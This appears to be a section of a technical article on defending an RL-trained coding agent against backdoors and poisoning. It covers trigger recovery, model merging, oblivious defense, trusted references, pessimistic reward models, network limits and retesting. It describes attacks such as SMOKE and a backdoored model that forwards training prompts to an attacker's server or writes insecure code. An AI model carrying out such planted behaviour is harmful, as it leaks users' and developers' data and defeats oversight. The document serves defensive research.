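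Fine-tuning works best when it contradicts the planted behavior, which requires knowing the trigger or the behavior. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows how a developer could learn the trigger from examples of the attack. The proof covers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker's training procedure takes labeled inputs, some with the trigger and some without, and produces a model that tells them apart. A developer with as many labeled inputs can run the same procedure and get a model that recognizes the trigger equally well.

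A secret key doesn't help such an attacker, because the key can influence the weights only through the same labels. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the trigger depended on a problem that cryptographers consider hard.

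The proof doesn't cover a supplier who writes a backdoor directly into the weights. It also assumes the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, which might come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from investigating an incident. As Kaneko points out, recognizing a trigger doesn't remove the behavior, but the company could use the recognizer to find triggered prompts and fine-tune the model on safe responses to them.

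### Repair by merging

Merging combines the weights of several models, most simply by averaging them. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) explains that developers do this to improve performance on one task or to combine skills from several. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes merging as a way to sanitize backdoored models. The hope is that merging will dilute a behavior planted in only one of the models.

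A rough calculation shows how much dilution might achieve. Suppose a clean model leaks with probability 10⁻¹² and a poisoned one with probability 0.5, and that averaging their weights also averages the log-odds of a leak, which is a simplification of how real networks behave. The merged model then leaks once in a million tasks, but the repair is incomplete. With the merged model as the reference and β = 0.04, the optimal policy leaks 2.2% of the time when a leak earns 0.4 more reward than an honest fix, and almost always when it earns 1 more.

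Merging may not dilute the behavior even that much. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a plain merge of a model fine-tuned on clean data with one fine-tuned on backdoor data. The merged model inherited the backdoor, just as merged models typically inherit other skills from their source models.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes SMOKE, an attack in which the adversary supplies a model whose backdoor activates when someone merges it with another. Cleaning the supplied model first weakened the attack somewhat, but fine-tuning could also activate the backdoor before the merge, and the merged model then inherited it. Cleaning the merged model helped to some extent, but the attack success rate stayed above 80% with one popular merging method. The paper advises developers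 to check models before and after merging.

To repair a model by merging, the defender needs a second model with compatible weights and without the same backdoor. The second model is usually another fine-tuned version of the same base model. If the adversary poisoned the base, both models may have the backdoor, in which case averaging their weights won't remove it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

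Some backdoors are impossible to detect, but a defender may be able to remove them anyway. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gets a random 15% of questions wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. If all three answers are right, which happens about 61% of the time, u cancels out and the result is x + y. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common result, without having to find out which questions the program gets wrong.

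Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of n input numbers. The defender gets a safe answer for an input as follows.

1. Pick two random points on a straight line through the input, in such a way that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over all allowed inputs.
2. Ask the suspect model for its answers at these two points.
3. Extend the line through the two answers to estimate the answer at the original input.
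4. Repeat with new points and take the median of the estimates.

The defender never uses the model's answer at the original input, which the supplier may have corrupted. Corrupting the answers at many of the random points would lower the model's average accuracy, which the defender can check with a few labeled examples. The number of questions doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n.

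But extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within a given tolerance, the basic method requires the suspect model's error on most inputs to be 20n times smaller than that tolerance, where n is how many numbers the input contains. For an input of 1,000 numbers, the error must be 20,000 times smaller. The paper improves on this when the noise in the true data is not malicious. It also covers polynomials and some simple yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees.

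The defender needs to know what kind of function gives the correct answers, but doesn't need to know anything about the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the defense needs some assumption of this kind. If the correct answers have no structure, answers to other questions don't help the defender find the correct answer to the question being asked, and cleaning the model is no easier than training a new one.

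This rules out using the method on the coding agent for now. The company would need a way to work out the right action in one repository from the agent's actions in other, randomly chosen repositories, and nobody knows of one. The method also returns single answers, while a KL penalty needs the reference's probability for each output. The paper calls its evidence preliminary and leaves practical use to future work.

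### A separate trusted model as the reference

The starting checkpoint and the reference can be different models. The company could start from the strongest model it can get and compute the penalty against one it trusts more, perhaps a smaller model it trained itself on carefully chosen text. The exact optimum depends on the reference, not the starting model, so this restores the first premise even if the starting model is poisoned. Lai and colleagues did not test a poisoned start with a clean reference, so the following calculation relies only on the closed-form solution.

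A smaller model solves fewer problems, and the optimal policy inherits this weakness. Suppose the leak and a working fix both earn 1 and a failed fix earns 0. The table compares the optimal policies for a poisoned strong reference and a trusted small one.

| Reference and task | Working fix | Leak (ε) | β | Honest solutions | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, poisoned; hard task | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 75% | 25% |
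| Small, trusted; easier task | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.00001% |
| Small, trusted; hard task | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.002% |
| Small, trusted; hard task | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.04 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

On the easier task, using the small reference barely reduces performance. On the hard one, it prevents the agent from using the strong model's capabilities. Lowering β restores performance but also raises the leak rate about fiftyfold. When a leak and a working fix earn the same reward, their relative odds in the optimal policy are the same as in the reference, whatever β is. So the small model must assign a much higher probability to an honest solution than to a harmful one, but it does not have to be good at the task.

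Harmless differences in style also add to the penalty. If the strong model's wording differs from the small model's by 0.1 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer diverges by 100 nats before training has changed anything. At β = 0.04 that is a penalty of 4, more than the whole range of the reward. The company would have to lower β a lot or first train the small model to write like the strong one, and that training could transfer the poison. The usual token-by-token comparison also requires both models to split text into the same tokens.

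A clean reference also does little to remove a backdoor in the starting model if the trigger never appears in training. The company can avoid this by starting from the trusted model too, but that model then has to learn, through reinforcement learning, everything the stronger model had already learned.

Models from separate sources may still have been trained on the same poisoned web pages. A company that pretrains its own reference has more control. It could add favorable text about AI to its pretraining data, as Tice and colleagues did, to reduce ordinary misbehavior, but this would not remove a specific planted command.

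### A cautious reward instead of a penalty

Developers who can't trust the reference might prefer not to keep their model close to it. They use the KL penalty partly because reward models overrate some unusual outputs, so a reward model without this fault would make the penalty less necessary. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to be cautious.

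They start with an ordinary reward model. For each prompt, they draw a batch of answers (typically 64) from an SFT model and pick the one that the reward model rates highest. They then adjust the reward model to lower this answer's score relative to that of an ordinary answer from the SFT model, while still requiring it to predict people's recorded preferences correctly. An answer therefore keeps a high score only if the preference data supports it.

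They tested this by training a billion-parameter model to summarize forum posts. A larger language model judged how often the trained model's summaries were better than human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Divergence | Win rate without penalty | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Cautious | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward led to very poor summaries, while the cautious reward led to the best result in the table. That result was barely better than the ordinary method's with a penalty. The experiment shows that the cautious reward makes a penalty unnecessary for this small model and task, but it is weak evidence about coding agents.

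This approach drops the guarantee's second premise, that the optimizer stays close to the reference. At a divergence of 114 nats, the KL bound does not limit harm unless ε is below about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰, so safety depends entirely on the reward.

It also does not remove a backdoor from the starting weights, and Kerkoporta showed that such a backdoor can survive reinforcement learning without a penalty. A cautious reward can discourage a planted output only when the output appears and receives a score, which practically never happens if the trigger is absent from the training prompts.

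The cautious reward might help against a planted output that does appear in training. If the SFT model produces the output with probability 0.001, then on average at least one in every 17 batches of 64 answers will contain it. When the reward model overrates that output, the adjustment should lower its score. But this wouldn't work if an adversary had also poisoned the preference data to support the output. The adjustment also requires a learned reward model, so it doesn't suit the company's coding agent, which gets its score from a program that runs tests.

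### Limiting what a planted action can earn

The remaining defenses are meant to keep optimization from worsening any poisoning the reference may still contain. Under the closed-form solution, an action that earns no more than the reference's average reward never becomes more common than it was in the reference. The company can therefore stop a planted behavior from growing without removing it, provided that it can keep the behavior's reward at or below that average.

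The attack by Lai and colleagues depends on a server that the model can reach during training. Blocking outside connections would remove the correct answers that made calling the server worthwhile. In their setup, Qwen3-8B answered correctly about 44% of the time unaided. If a blocked call leaves the model without an answer, its average reward is 0.44 lower than for an unaided attempt. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy's call rate would then fall from 0.1% to about 2 in 100 million. If the environment instead lets the model answer unaided after a blocked call, the call doesn't reduce the reward and the rate stays at 0.1%. Withholding the reward after any forbidden connection is therefore better than only blocking it.

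A coding agent may need some network access, for example to install software. The company can then allow a short list of addresses and record every attempt to reach others. This check is much simpler than judging transcripts, where the automated auditors failed, because it depends only on where a call goes, not on whether it looks harmful.

Private training tasks also make the attack harder, because the attacker's server found its answers in public datasets. It could pass other questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than either victim. An attacker targeting a frontier developer may not have a stronger model, but Lai and colleagues expect that even partial help could earn some extra reward.

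Network limits don't prevent harm that needs no connection, such as planted code that passes every test but contains a security flaw. To prevent that, the company has to improve the score itself, for instance by adding security checks, which protect only against the flaws they catch. Harmful content can also spread without raising the score if it accompanies correct answers, as the insecure code did in one of Lai and colleagues' experiments.

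### Testing again after reinforcement learning

Lai and colleagues warn developers not to assume that a model that looked clean before reinforcement learning will be safe afterwards. Testing again is worthwhile because a behavior is easier to find once it has become more frequent. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a 13% call rate on unfamiliar questions. At that rate, 22 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one call, whereas a rate of 0.1% would require about 3,000. The test should record tool use and network requests as well as answers.

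If a developer waits until the end of training to test the model, the attacker's server receives every question the model forwards in the meantime. Lai and colleagues point out that an attack without a trigger could collect thousands of training prompts before anyone noticed. A developer can limit the leak by testing saved checkpoints during the run and stopping if tool use changes sharply.

Testing afterwards also makes a trigger easier to find. If reinforcement learning has directly rewarded a triggered behavior, the trigger must appear in the developer's training prompts. In one of Lai and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was an ordinary instruction for multiple-choice questions. A developer could list the phrases that recur in its training prompts and compare the model's tool use with and without each one. This would not find a trigger that never appeared in training.
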